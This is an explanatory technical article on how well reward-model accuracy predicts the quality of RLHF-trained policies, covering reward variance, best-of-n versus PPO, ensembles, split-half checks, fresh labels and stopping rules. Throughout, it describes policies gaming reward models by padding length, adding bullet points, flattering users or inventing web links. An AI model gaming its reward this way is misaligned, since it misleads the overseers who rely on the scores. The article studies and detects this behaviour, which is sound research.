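Chen and colleagues attribute their result to overfitting, but a reward model that overfits normally loses accuracy on test data. Their reward models were also trained for different lengths of time, from 2 to 5,730 steps. Longer training tends to widen the gaps between scores, so the scale of the scores, rather than overfitting, may have hurt the policies. The researchers acknowledge that they tested one dataset, one family of policies and one reward model architecture. Their results don't justify deliberately choosing a less accurate reward model.

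### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a better-supported reason why an accurate reward model can disappoint. Policy-gradient training learns from differences between the scores of responses that the policy is likely to give. If those scores are nearly equal, there is little to learn from, even if they are in the right order. The relevant quantity is the reward variance for a prompt $x$,

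$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big],$$

which is half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses sampled from the policy.

A prompt with only two possible responses shows how reward variance relates to learning speed. Suppose the policy gives the better response with probability $p$, and the reward model scores it $g$ higher than the other. The reward variance is then $p(1-p)g^2$. Training follows the slope of average reward with respect to the log-odds of the better response, which is $p(1-p)g$. The reward model ranks the pair correctly in all three rows of the table.

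| Chance of the better response | Score gap | Reward variance | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.00 | 0.500 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.050 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

In the second row, the reward model gives the responses nearly the same reward. In the third, it separates them well, but the policy almost never produces the better one. The same reward model can therefore work well for one policy and be nearly useless for another.

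Razin and colleagues prove a general version for language models. Let $t_\gamma$ be the training time needed to raise the expected reward on a prompt by $\gamma$. If $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, then

$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; C\cdot\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}.$$

The factor $C$ depends on $\gamma$, on the KL coefficient, on the maximum response length and on how strongly the network's outputs react to changes in its parameters. The bound applies to the gold reward as well as to the proxy. Cutting the variance to one eighth doubles the minimum time, and cutting it to a thousandth multiplies the minimum time by ten. This is only a lower bound, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast training. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small training steps.

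A proof for a simplified setting, where each response has its own adjustable weight, shows that policy training can be arbitrarily slower with a perfectly accurate reward model than with one that gets almost every pair wrong. In the proof, the accurate model gives nearly equal scores to all the likely responses, while the inaccurate model scores one good response far above everything else and ranks the rest badly. The construction is extreme, but it shows that no level of accuracy rules out slow training. Best-of-$n$ sampling doesn't have this problem, because a perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best of the $n$ responses, however small the gaps between their scores.

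Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by $c$ multiplies their variance by $c^2$, so comparing variance between reward models makes sense only once their scores are on a common scale. Normalising doesn't make the variances equal, because a reward model can spread its scores widely over responses in general and still give similar scores to the responses a particular policy writes.

### An experiment with on-policy and off-policy training pairs

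Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, an open language model. They trained five reward models on response pairs for prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. ArmoRM, an open reward model, served as the gold reward and labelled all the pairs. The five reward models differed in the share of prompts that had on-policy pairs, meaning responses sampled from the starting policy. The other prompts kept UltraFeedback's own responses, which came from other models. The researchers also built an artificial reward model by squeezing the gold scores together without changing their order, which gave it perfect accuracy and low variance. They optimised the policy against each reward model three times, using RLOO, a policy-gradient algorithm that needs less computing power than PPO.

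| Prompts with on-policy training pairs | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Place by gold reward after one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% | 3rd |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% | 2nd |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% | 1st |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% | 4th |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% | 6th |
| Artificial model | 0.111 | 100% | 100% | 5th |

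The last column shows the only order without ties that reproduces Razin and colleagues' published rank correlations with gold reward. The column doesn't appear in the paper.

Of the five trained reward models, the one trained without on-policy pairs had the highest off-policy accuracy, at 76.2%, but it was right on only 58.7% of pairs sampled from the policy. The model trained only on on-policy pairs was right on 63.0% of off-policy pairs and 66.0% of on-policy pairs. A team using an off-policy test set would have chosen the first model, which led to the worst policy.

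The published correlations with the increase in gold reward after one epoch look very bad for accuracy.

| Property of the reward model | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| On-policy accuracy | −0.28 | 0.20 |
| Off-policy accuracy | −0.51 | −0.54 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.94 | 0.83 |

Razin and colleagues warn that the negative correlations may not hold for other reward models, because the set includes the artificial reward model with perfect accuracy and low variance. That model has a large influence on the results. With the order in the earlier table and only the five trained reward models, the Spearman correlation is 0.6 for on-policy accuracy, −0.3 for off-policy accuracy and 0.7 for the average of the two. It is also 0.6 for reward variance, which puts the five models in the same order as on-policy accuracy does.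 The Pearson correlation between variance and on-policy accuracy is above 0.99, so without the artificial model we can't tell from the experiment which of them made the difference. With five or six reward models, even a rank correlation of 0.7 could be due to chance.

The artificial model shows that low variance can slow training, as the theorem predicts. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the proxy reward models raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself, whose variance was only 0.256. But with longer training against a proxy, the gold reward levelled off sooner and could fall. More accurate reward models also tended to reach a given gold reward with less KL divergence.

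High reward variance doesn't make up for low accuracy either. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues optimised several policies against four public reward models. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest RewardBench score and the highest variance for every policy. Training against it produced the largest increases in the reward it assigned, but the gold reward didn't rise correspondingly because the model was inaccurate. Which of the four reward models worked best depended on the policy, and it wasn't necessarily the most accurate one.

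The theory may explain part of the accuracy paradox. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the reward model that led to the best policy gave more variable rewards than the most accurate one did for relevance and completeness, but less variable rewards for factuality.

### Best-of-n sampling and policy training

Held-out accuracy predicts the results of best-of-n sampling much better than those of policy training. *RewardBench 2* scored 113 reward models on its benchmark, in which a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four. It then used each reward model to choose among 16 responses from the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT on seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. The average benchmark score and the average test result had a Pearson correlation of 0.87. The factuality part of the benchmark was the best predictor, and the mathematics part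 was particularly good at predicting results in mathematics and coding.

For PPO, they trained the same starting policy with each of 17 reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a version trained directly on similar preference data, without a reward model, scored 60.3. The benchmark identified poor reward models, but every reasonably good one whose design suited the policy brought it to about 60, even though their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Similarly, Ivison and colleagues found in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) that reward models with different benchmark accuracies performed about equally well in PPO.

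The evaluation may explain part of this plateau. The developers reported each policy's best intermediate checkpoint over a variety of settings, so a policy that improved and then deteriorated would receive its peak score. A team that trains for a fixed number of steps could see larger differences between reward models. Tests of mathematics and knowledge may also miss qualities that a reward model affects more, such as tone.

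The choice of base model mattered much more than the benchmark score. If the reward model and the policy came from different lineages, the policy performed far worse, even with some of the top-scoring reward models. This happened even when the lineages were closely related. Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both come from the Llama 3.1 base model, but reward models built on the Instruct version were poor at training the Tulu policy. Results also dropped if the reward model had trained on prompts from a different source than the PPO prompts. A weaker KL penalty didn't close the gap.

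The same reward models remained useful for best-of-n sampling with responses from the same Tulu model, so the mismatch presumably hurts performance mainly after training has begun to change the policy's responses. *RewardBench 2* recommends copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own base model, rather than downloading the reward model itself. The PPO experiments covered only reward models that used the same tokeniser as the policy, because combining models with different tokenisers is difficult, so they provide no evidence about more distant lineages.

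A third use of reward models, between these two, is to label preference pairs for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), in which a policy learns from a fixed set of pairs. Frick and colleagues (2024) designed their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, to predict the results of RLHF and tested its metrics with DPO. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this test is limited to static training data. In DPO, the reward model doesn't have to score new responses that the policy discovers during training, as it does in PPO.

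*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models of different sizes. RewardBench scores generally reflected reward model quality, but a higher score didn't always lead to a better result on ArenaHard, a test of chat quality. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer responses, while the 72-billion-parameter model kept lengths much more stable and gave the best ArenaHard scores. The paper concluded that a reward model's vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more than its benchmark score.

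### Mistakes that don't hurt the policy

Another reason for the loose connection is that accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, while some have no effect on the policy. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study a simplified policy in which training pushes each response's weight up or down by

$$\text{push on } y = \pi(y)\times\big(r(y) - \text{average reward}\big).$$

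Training generally makes responses that score below the policy's average less likely, so it usually doesn't matter if a reward model ranks two such responses in the wrong order.

Some reward model mistakes even help. Suppose the policy gives an excellent response 0.1% of the time, a mediocre one 10% of the time and bad ones otherwise, with gold rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.82. The push on a response is its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average. This is 0.162 for the mediocre response and 0.0018 for the excellent one, a ratio of about 90. The policy therefore soon gives the mediocre response almost every time. Training then nearly stops, because the average reward is close to 0.8 and the excellent response, now even rarer, has an advantage of only 0.2.

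If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, only the excellent response scores above the average, and its probability rises from the start. This reward model is less accurate but leads to the best response sooner. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the excellent response is rare enough at the start. In their proof, changing the weight of one response doesn't change the weights of the others. In a real language model, learning to give a mediocre response can make similar, better responses more likely, so the mistake wouldn't always help.

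They used this idea to define a harm-aware accuracy. For one preferred response $y^+$ and one rejected response $y^-$, the reward model gets credit if

$$r(y^-) < \max\big\{r(y^+),\ \bar r\big\},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score of the policy's own responses to the prompt. If $\bar r$ is 2.0, a reward model that scores the preferred response 0.5 and the rejected one 1.0 gets the pair right under this rule, though not under ordinary accuracy. Computing $\bar r$ takes some extra samples from the policy, but the team can use the same samples for every reward model.

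Shang and colleagues compared the two metrics on 13 reward models with a wide range of *RewardBench 2* scores. They optimised four policies, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, against each reward model and ran each combination three times. ArmoRM again served as the gold reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the increase in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but both metrics' correlations with it stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative. Results were similar with a different gold reward model, and with a GPT model comparing the policies' responses.

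These correlations are much lower than the 0.61 that Wen and colleagues found for PPO, probably because the two studies compared different kinds of reward models. Wen and colleagues used ten copies of the same model with different amounts of label noise. The 13 models that Shang and colleagues compared had different designs, so they could differ in variance, lineage and shortcuts as well as in accuracy.

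### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Lai and colleagues describe two reward models with almost the same accuracy but opposite results. Both were generative reward models, which write an explanation before choosing the better response.

| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on *RewardBench 2* | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy on Preference Proxy Evaluations | 65.2% | 65.1% |
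| Correct choices on HelpSteer3 with a faulty explanation | 40.0% | 59.0% |

The researchers trained the same policy, Qwen3-8B, with either Qwen3-14B or RRM-32B as the reward model. The reward rose steadily in both cases. Results on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following kept improving with Qwen3-14B but collapsed with RRM-32B.

To look for the cause, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each choice and check whether the reward model's explanation agreed with it. In one of their examples, a user describes a presentation that went terribly. The reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but only because that reply has bullet points. A policy trained on such judgements may learn to write bullet points instead of sympathetic replies.

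Across seven reward models, accuracy had Pearson correlations of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the trained policies' average results, while the share of choices that were both correct and soundly explained had correlations of 0.92 to 0.96. The low correlations for accuracy are largely due to one model, RRM-32B. Without it, the published results give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy. Accuracy was therefore reasonably informative for the other six models, which are closely related and all based on Qwen3, but failed badly for RRM-32B.

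The near-perfect correlations for sound explanations are less reliable than they look because they come from only seven reward models, four of which Lai and colleagues trained themselves, including two trained specifically to give better explanations. The method also depends on how Gemini grades explanations, and it doesn't work for reward models that return only a number. But the large difference between Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B shows how checking explanations can reveal a problem that accuracy misses.

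### Whether the test pairs should come from the policy

The studies seem to disagree on whether a team should measure accuracy on its own policy's responses. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high off-policy but low on-policy accuracy were poor at training policies and tended to cause reward hacking. Wen and colleagues built test sets from the responses of four language models and compared the Spearman correlations between accuracy and the share of gain. They concluded that sampling from the policy may be unnecessary.

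| Source of the test responses | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Original RewardBench responses | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3 8B (the optimised policy) | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.70 | 0.53 |

The policy's own responses gave the lowest correlation for best-of-n and the highest for PPO. Wen and colleagues report uncertainties of about 0.03 to 0.05 for the four sampled sets, so the small advantage under PPO may be due to chance. The results don't support a general preference for on-policy pairs, but they aren't strong evidence against using them with PPO.

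The disagreement is probably due to how the reward models differed. Flipping random labels makes a reward model worse on all kinds of responses, so the noisy models will score below the clean ones on almost any test set. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues, the reward models were trained on different kinds of responses, and each did best on the kind it was trained on. Retraining with newly collected pairs also changes the kinds of responses a reward model learns from, so on-policy accuracy is essential in that case. If a team has only cleaned the labels on its old pairs, an off-policy test set should usually be enough to tell whether the new reward model is better.

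There is more agreement about prompts. Shang and colleagues found that accuracy on the prompts used for policy training was much more predictive than accuracy on *RewardBench 2*. Wen and colleagues found that the correlation under PPO weakened steadily as they rewrote more of the test prompts, though best-of-n was less sensitive. Under best-of-n, accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with the policy's results in mathematics, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on the other categories. Under PPO, even accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at only 0.15 with results in mathematics, perhaps because training on one type of prompt affects the others.

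*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, claims to correlate significantly better with best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks do. For a team with a particular use in mind, accuracy on a few hundred preference pairs from its own prompts is probably a better guide than rank on a general leaderboard.

### When a gain in accuracy is good evidence

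A high correlation over many reward models can also mislead a team that is choosing between two good ones. If the candidates' accuracies are close together, the same amount of scatter in the policies' results hides more of the relationship. Suppose results rise in a straight line with accuracy, with equal scatter everywhere, and the correlation over the full range is $r$. For a group of candidates whose accuracies have only a fraction $k$ of the original spread, it falls to

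$$r_k = \frac{kr}{\sqrt{1-r^2+k^2r^2}}.$$

If both quantities are also roughly normally distributed, the more accurate of two random candidates leads to the better policy with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac1\pi\arcsin r_k$. The table's starting values are the correlation of 0.87 that *RewardBench 2* reports for best-of-n and the Pearson correlation of 0.64 that Wen et al. report for PPO.

| Spread of accuracies | Best-of-n: correlation | More accurate one wins | PPO: correlation | More accurate one wins |
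|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full range | 0.87 | 84% | 0.64 | 72% |
| Half | 0.66 | 73% | 0.38 | 63% |
| One fifth | 0.33 | 61% | 0.16 | 55% |

The real relationships aren't exactly linear. The PPO results in *RewardBench 2* plateau, which suggests that the bottom right figure may still be too optimistic for good reward models. For two such models with similar accuracies, choosing the more accurate one before PPO would then be little better than choosing at random.

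A gain in held-out accuracy is good evidence that the new reward model will produce a better policy if the old and new reward models share a base model, a loss and a source of responses, and differ only in the quality or amount of their labels. The gain should be larger than sampling error could explain and should appear on the prompts that the policy will train on. It is stronger evidence for best-of-n than for PPO, and stronger if the old reward model was poor, because benchmarks distinguish poor reward models from decent ones.

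If the old and new reward models come from different families, or are both already good, higher held-out accuracy is weak evidence that the new one will train a better policy. In those cases, a team that plans to use PPO should also compare the models' reward variance, by sampling perhaps ten responses to each of a few hundred prompts and normalising the scores. A new reward model with slightly higher accuracy but half the variance could easily slow training down.

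A reward model that gains accuracy on off-policy pairs can still lead to a worse policy if its on-policy accuracy falls, as it did for the reward model that Razin and colleagues trained without on-policy pairs.

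## Checking the reward model while the policy is being optimised

Held-out accuracy stays the same throughout policy training, so a team needs other measurements to tell whether the reward model still works on what the policy now writes. The easiest checks use numbers that the training software already produces, so they can run all the time. A team can save the most laborious checks, in which people compare checkpoints of the policy, for a handful of checkpoints.

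### Scores, length and KL

The reward model already scores every response during training, so plotting the average score and its spread takes almost no extra work. The plot is most informative alongside the scores that the reward model gives its own preference data. Bai and colleagues made this comparison for a policy trained to be both helpful and harmless. Its helpfulness scores fell within the usual range of the helpfulness data, but its harmlessness scores sat in the upper tail of the harmlessness data, where the reward model had seen few examples. A single average over all the prompts would have hidden this difference. Around the same time, many of their policies were giving the same exaggerated replies to any remotely sensitive question, such as urging users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had over-optimised for harmlessness and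 under-optimised for helpfulness.

The spread of scores among responses to the same prompt shows how much the policy can still learn. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), which trained a small language model on questions with known answers, 57% of the groups of eight responses were either all right or all wrong, and the rewards gave almost no usable signal in those groups. When the spread shrinks, the policy may have settled on good answers or on a trick that the reward model scores highly, and the spread alone can't distinguish between them.

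Length and formatting are worth logging because policies often exploit them, but longer responses don't prove that anything is wrong. In the same experiment, responses grew longer without any rise in reward. The reward was an estimated probability that the answer was correct, so the researchers could compare its average with the share of answers that were correct, using an answer key that played no part in the reward. Over 25,600 samples and 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy. A team with some checkable prompts can run this test with little extra work, although it provides little information about open-ended prompts.

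KL divergence can't show whether the policy has moved somewhere bad. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, points out that a policy can adopt a sycophantic tone with very little effect on total KL. Suppose 5% of the starting policy's responses flatter the user and training raises this to 60%, with no other change. The KL divergence is then

$$0.6\log\frac{0.60}{0.05} + 0.4\log\frac{0.40}{0.95} \approx 1.1 \text{ nats}.$$

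Stiennon and colleagues' two final summarisation policies had KL divergences of 14 and 18 nats from their starting point, so an extra nat would be hard to see on a graph.

The survey also warns that when a team watches for particular features one at a time, new problems keep appearing as it fixes the old ones. It describes a broader method, which is to change the policy's outputs in controlled ways during training and see how the scores change. For instance, a team could strip the bullet points from 200 responses without changing the content. If the scores fall sharply, much of the reward is coming from formatting. The method works only for features that someone thinks to test.

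*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) tries to avoid naming the features in advance. It measures how unusual a response is in the reward model's internal representation and proposes stopping training early when outliers become common. An unusual response can also be a good one, so an alarm is best treated as a reason to read some samples. Liu and colleagues suggest looking in particular at responses that get very high rewards but do poorly on independent checks.

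### Disagreement among several reward models

If several reward models make different mistakes, a response that exploits one of them should get a lower score from the others. A team can log this disagreement as a warning or build it into the reward. Either way, the models' scores need a common zero, because the pairwise loss fixes only the differences between a model's scores for the same prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues trained with a small added penalty that pulls each pair's scores towards zero. For logging, a team can instead subtract each model's average score over several responses to a prompt from its score for each response.

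*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested three ways to combine five reward models into one reward. One takes the average and another takes the lowest score. The last subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

$$R = \text{mean} - \lambda\times\text{variance}.$$

The table applies them to three invented responses, with $\lambda = 0.5$, the value that worked best for best-of-n sampling in the paper.

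| Response | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Bad answer that fools one model | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 6.0 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.78 |
| Bad answer that fools them all | 2.9, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.00 |

Averaging scores both bad answers above the good one. The other two methods reject the bad answer that only one model overrates, but all three methods give the highest reward to the bad answer that every model overrates.

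The researchers labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters, then flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. They also ran the experiments without flipping any labels. The five reward models in each ensemble had the same data and settings but different random seeds. Reward models trained this way reached 60–75% accuracy on validation data.

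In best-of-n sampling with 44-million-parameter reward models and up to 12,500 responses per prompt, ensembles improved the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average result for single reward models. Taking the ensemble's lowest score or penalising disagreement between its members prevented overoptimisation with both clean and noisy labels, but averaging the scores didn't prevent it with noisy labels. Under PPO, the first two methods reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, to stop it completely. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward.

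Later results are less encouraging. All the models in each of those ensembles started from the same pretrained model, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that this limits how much the ensemble's members differ. On Reddit summaries, they used their largest reward models for best-of-n sampling and had a bigger reward model compare the selected summaries with those of the starting policy. The selected summaries won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared a pretrained model, and 90% with five that were each pretrained separately. Separate pretraining is far too expensive for most teams, and it didn't remove the shared shortcuts, such as giving higher scores to lists.

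*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found a similar result with language models as evaluators. Using several evaluators instead of one made the reward smoother, but with long enough training the reward still rose while true accuracy on school mathematics problems fell.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why disagreement can't reveal a shared error. Suppose $J$ reward models have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$. Then

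$$\text{error variance of the average} = \sigma^2\left(\frac1J + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right),\qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho),$$

where disagreement is the average squared distance of the models' scores from their mean, once the scores share a common zero. For five reward models with $\sigma^2 = 1$, the results are as follows.

| Correlation between errors | Error variance of the average | Expected disagreement |
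|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The ensemble whose members agree most is the least reliable. More generally, if every model overrates a response by $h$, the scores are the same as if the response were better by $h$ and no model had overrated it. The scores alone can't distinguish these cases, so a team needs an outside measure of quality. Low disagreement is therefore weak evidence that the scores are accurate, though rising disagreement is a good reason to investigate.

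### The split-half test

A second reward model that isn't used to train the policy can serve as a check, because the policy hasn't directly optimised against it. To test this, Bai and colleagues split their preference data (about 140,000 comparisons, roughly 96,000 on helpfulness and 44,000 on harmlessness) in half and trained a set of reward models, which they call preference models, on each half. They then trained policies against the models from the "train" half and used the models from the "test" half only to score the results. A policy that has merely learned the quirks of its own reward model should score worse with the other one.

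The researchers used seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and ran two series of the experiment. In one, policies of all seven sizes trained against the same 52-billion-parameter train model. In the other, each policy trained against a train model of its own size. Test models of all seven sizes scored every policy throughout training, which gave 49 sets of scores per series. To give the scores a common zero, the researchers subtracted each test model's average score on several thousand held-out samples.

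In every case, the scores from the train and test reward models agreed closely at first and later diverged, with the train model giving the higher score. In the run described in most detail, the scores stayed close for about 150,000 training samples. Early in training, the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

Bai and colleagues concluded that larger preference models are more robust. Larger test models separated the policies more clearly after 200,000 training samples, and policies trained against small preference models eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter test model. This evidence is only suggestive. Subtracting an average doesn't put the scores on the same scale, so some of the clearer separation could come from larger models spreading their scores more widely. The 52-billion-parameter test model was also most similar to the train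 model of the same size, which may have raised the scores of policies trained against that train model.

The researchers say that the experiments are not conclusive, since the two halves may share the same errors. The same crowdworkers labelled both halves, and mostly the same 52-billion-parameter language models generated the responses. Eisenstein and colleagues add that both sets of reward models started from base models with the same pretraining data, so the test may understate reward hacking. A widening gap between the two reward models' scores is still good evidence that the policy is exploiting errors peculiar to one of them. If both scores keep rising together, the policy may be improving or exploiting errors that both models share.

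The test lowers the reward model's accuracy only slightly. A formula that Bai and colleagues fitted to their helpfulness results implies that halving the training data lowers accuracy by at most about one percentage point. To avoid even this loss, teams can train the policy against a reward model trained on all the data and use a smaller one, trained on data from a different source, for checking.

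The developers of Llama 2 made a similar check using a more general reward model, trained on a variety of public preference datasets, and saw no divergence from it. They suggested that frequent updates to the reward model and the policy might be the reason. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) gives this explanation some support. In its simulations, overoptimisation diminished over repeated rounds, though the improvement levelled off after three. But the main Llama 2 reward models were also trained partly on public preference data, so they may have shared some of the general model's errors.

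The second scorer is more useful if it comes from a different model family and was trained on different data. Eisenstein and colleagues checked their policies with a large reward model trained on the same preferences as the smaller reward models, and with a general language model prompted to choose the better response. Checking with the general model revealed more reward hacking.

### Fresh labels on checkpoint samples

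A team can check directly whether the reward model still ranks the policy's responses correctly by collecting new comparisons. They sample two responses per prompt from a policy checkpoint, have annotators choose the better one without seeing the reward model's scores, and compute the reward model's accuracy on these pairs. With 500 pairs, the 95% interval is about plus or minus 4 points, which is narrow enough to detect a large fall in accuracy.

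Old labels can sometimes replace new ones. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe fresh human comparisons as costly and slow, and instead retrain the reward model on existing pairs with importance weights. Each pair from the starting policy $\pi_0$ gets the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi(y^+)\,\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^+)\,\pi_0(y^-)},$$

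where $\pi$ is the current policy, $y^+$ the preferred response and $y^-$ the other one. Pairs that the current policy would be likely to produce count for more. The same weights could turn accuracy on old held-out pairs into an estimate of accuracy on the current policy's pairs.

But a few pairs soon get nearly all the weight. A standard inequality shows that $N$ weighted pairs carry at most as much information as $Ne^{-2\mathrm{KL}}$ new ones. At a KL divergence of 1 nat, 1,000 old pairs carry no more information than 135 new ones. The limit falls to 18 at 2 nats and to less than one at 5 nats. Ackermann and colleagues discuss flattening the weights, which makes the estimate steadier but biases it towards the old responses. For a policy 10 or 20 nats away, there is no good substitute for new labels.

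A fall in on-policy accuracy doesn't always mean the reward model has got worse, since a better policy also produces pairs that are closer in quality. Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on all their data, which included responses from three successively better groups of models. Its test accuracy on those groups was 74%, 70% and 67%. Having two annotators label some of the pairs at each checkpoint can help a team tell the two causes apart. If accuracy falls while the annotators agree as often as before, the reward model is probably getting worse. If agreement falls as well, at least some of the loss comes from closer pairs.

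Accuracy on pairs from a single checkpoint can also be high when the reward model favours a flaw that all the responses share. Suppose the policy now makes every answer twice as long as it should be. Both responses in each pair are too long, so annotators choose between them on other grounds, and the reward model can predict those choices well while still rewarding the extra length. Detecting this requires some pairs that compare a checkpoint's response with one from the starting policy or an earlier checkpoint.

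### Human comparison of checkpoints

Comparisons between checkpoints also show whether the policy is getting better. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with two models at once, choosing one of the two replies at each turn and continuing from it. The researchers converted these choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess, where a 400-point lead here means 10-to-1 odds of being preferred. Under the Bradley–Terry model, one unit of reward corresponds to 174 Elo points, so the reward model's scores can be used to predict how often people will prefer each checkpoint.

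The crowdworkers' Elo scores rose considerably during training, but they fell well short of the predictions. To find out why, Bai and colleagues compared four versions of the scores:

- the reward model's average score during training, on held-out prompts;
- its average score on the crowdworkers' actual conversations;
- Elo scores calculated from the reward model's own choice at each turn of those conversations;
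- Elo scores calculated from the crowdworkers' choices.

Moving from held-out prompts to real conversations lowered the predictions a lot and explained a significant share of the gap, though the paper gives no percentage. On the held-out prompts, the policy wrote one reply at the end of a conversation that other models had produced. With the crowdworkers, it continued conversations that the two models under test had written. Using the reward model's choices instead of its average scores made no significant difference, so the size of the scores wasn't the main problem. The rest of the gap was real disagreement between the reward model and the crowdworkers.

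A team that saw only the predicted and actual Elo scores might blame the reward model for the whole gap between them and retrain it, even though much of the gap came from unrepresentative prompts. Scoring the human-evaluation conversations with the reward model takes a few minutes and separates the two causes.

Human comparisons can't reveal what the annotators overlook. Bai and colleagues didn't expect their crowdworkers to check many facts, and the workers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. A policy could therefore learn to win more comparisons by inventing links. Specialist reviewers or automatic checks of particular claims can catch some of these errors.

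The other limitation of human evaluation is its cost, which can be reduced. For Llama 2, Meta chose among most candidates by reward score and kept formal human evaluation for major versions. It also included responses from both the new and the previous model in the next round of preference labelling, which compared the two at no extra cost.

### When to stop and which checkpoint to keep

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EvalStop*, propose evaluating the policy at regular intervals on something other than the reward model, stopping after two consecutive declines, and keeping the best checkpoint. They tested this rule in a simulator of a computing cluster. In 60% of the simulated RLHF runs, quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell. In the rest, it improved until the end.

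| Rule | Declining runs that it stopped | False-alarm rate on healthy runs |
|---|---|---|
| Two consecutive declines in quality | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Stop at a fixed point in the run | 100% | 64.5% |
| Stop when the training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% |

Stopping after a single decline risked more false alarms, and requiring four declines almost never stopped a run. Checking after every 5% of the run saved 24% of the planned computing time, while checking after every 30% saved less than 1%.

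These tests did not train a real policy, and the simulated quality curves were designed to rise and fall as the rule expects. Human win rates are also much noisier. If quality had levelled off and results varied only by chance, any three measurements in a row would show two consecutive declines one time in six. With human labels, it is better to require a total fall larger than sampling error could explain.

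Suppose a team evaluates six checkpoints. At each checkpoint, annotators label 500 pairs of its responses. From the second checkpoint on, they also compare 500 of its responses with responses from the starting policy. The numbers in the table are invented. The reward model's accuracy on the original held-out set stays at 68% throughout.

| KL (nats) | Proxy reward | Second reward model | Fresh on-policy accuracy | Human win rate against the start |
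|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 68% | 50% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 67% | 61% |
| 9 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 65% | 66% |
| 16 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 62% | 72% |
| 25 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 60% | 68% |
| 36 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 58% | 60% |

The proxy reward keeps rising smoothly after quality starts to fall, so its curve doesn't show when the decline begins. At 16 nats, a reward gain of 2.0 predicts a win rate of roughly 88%, but people prefer the policy only 72% of the time. At 36 nats, the predicted win rate is 95%, while the actual rate is 60%.

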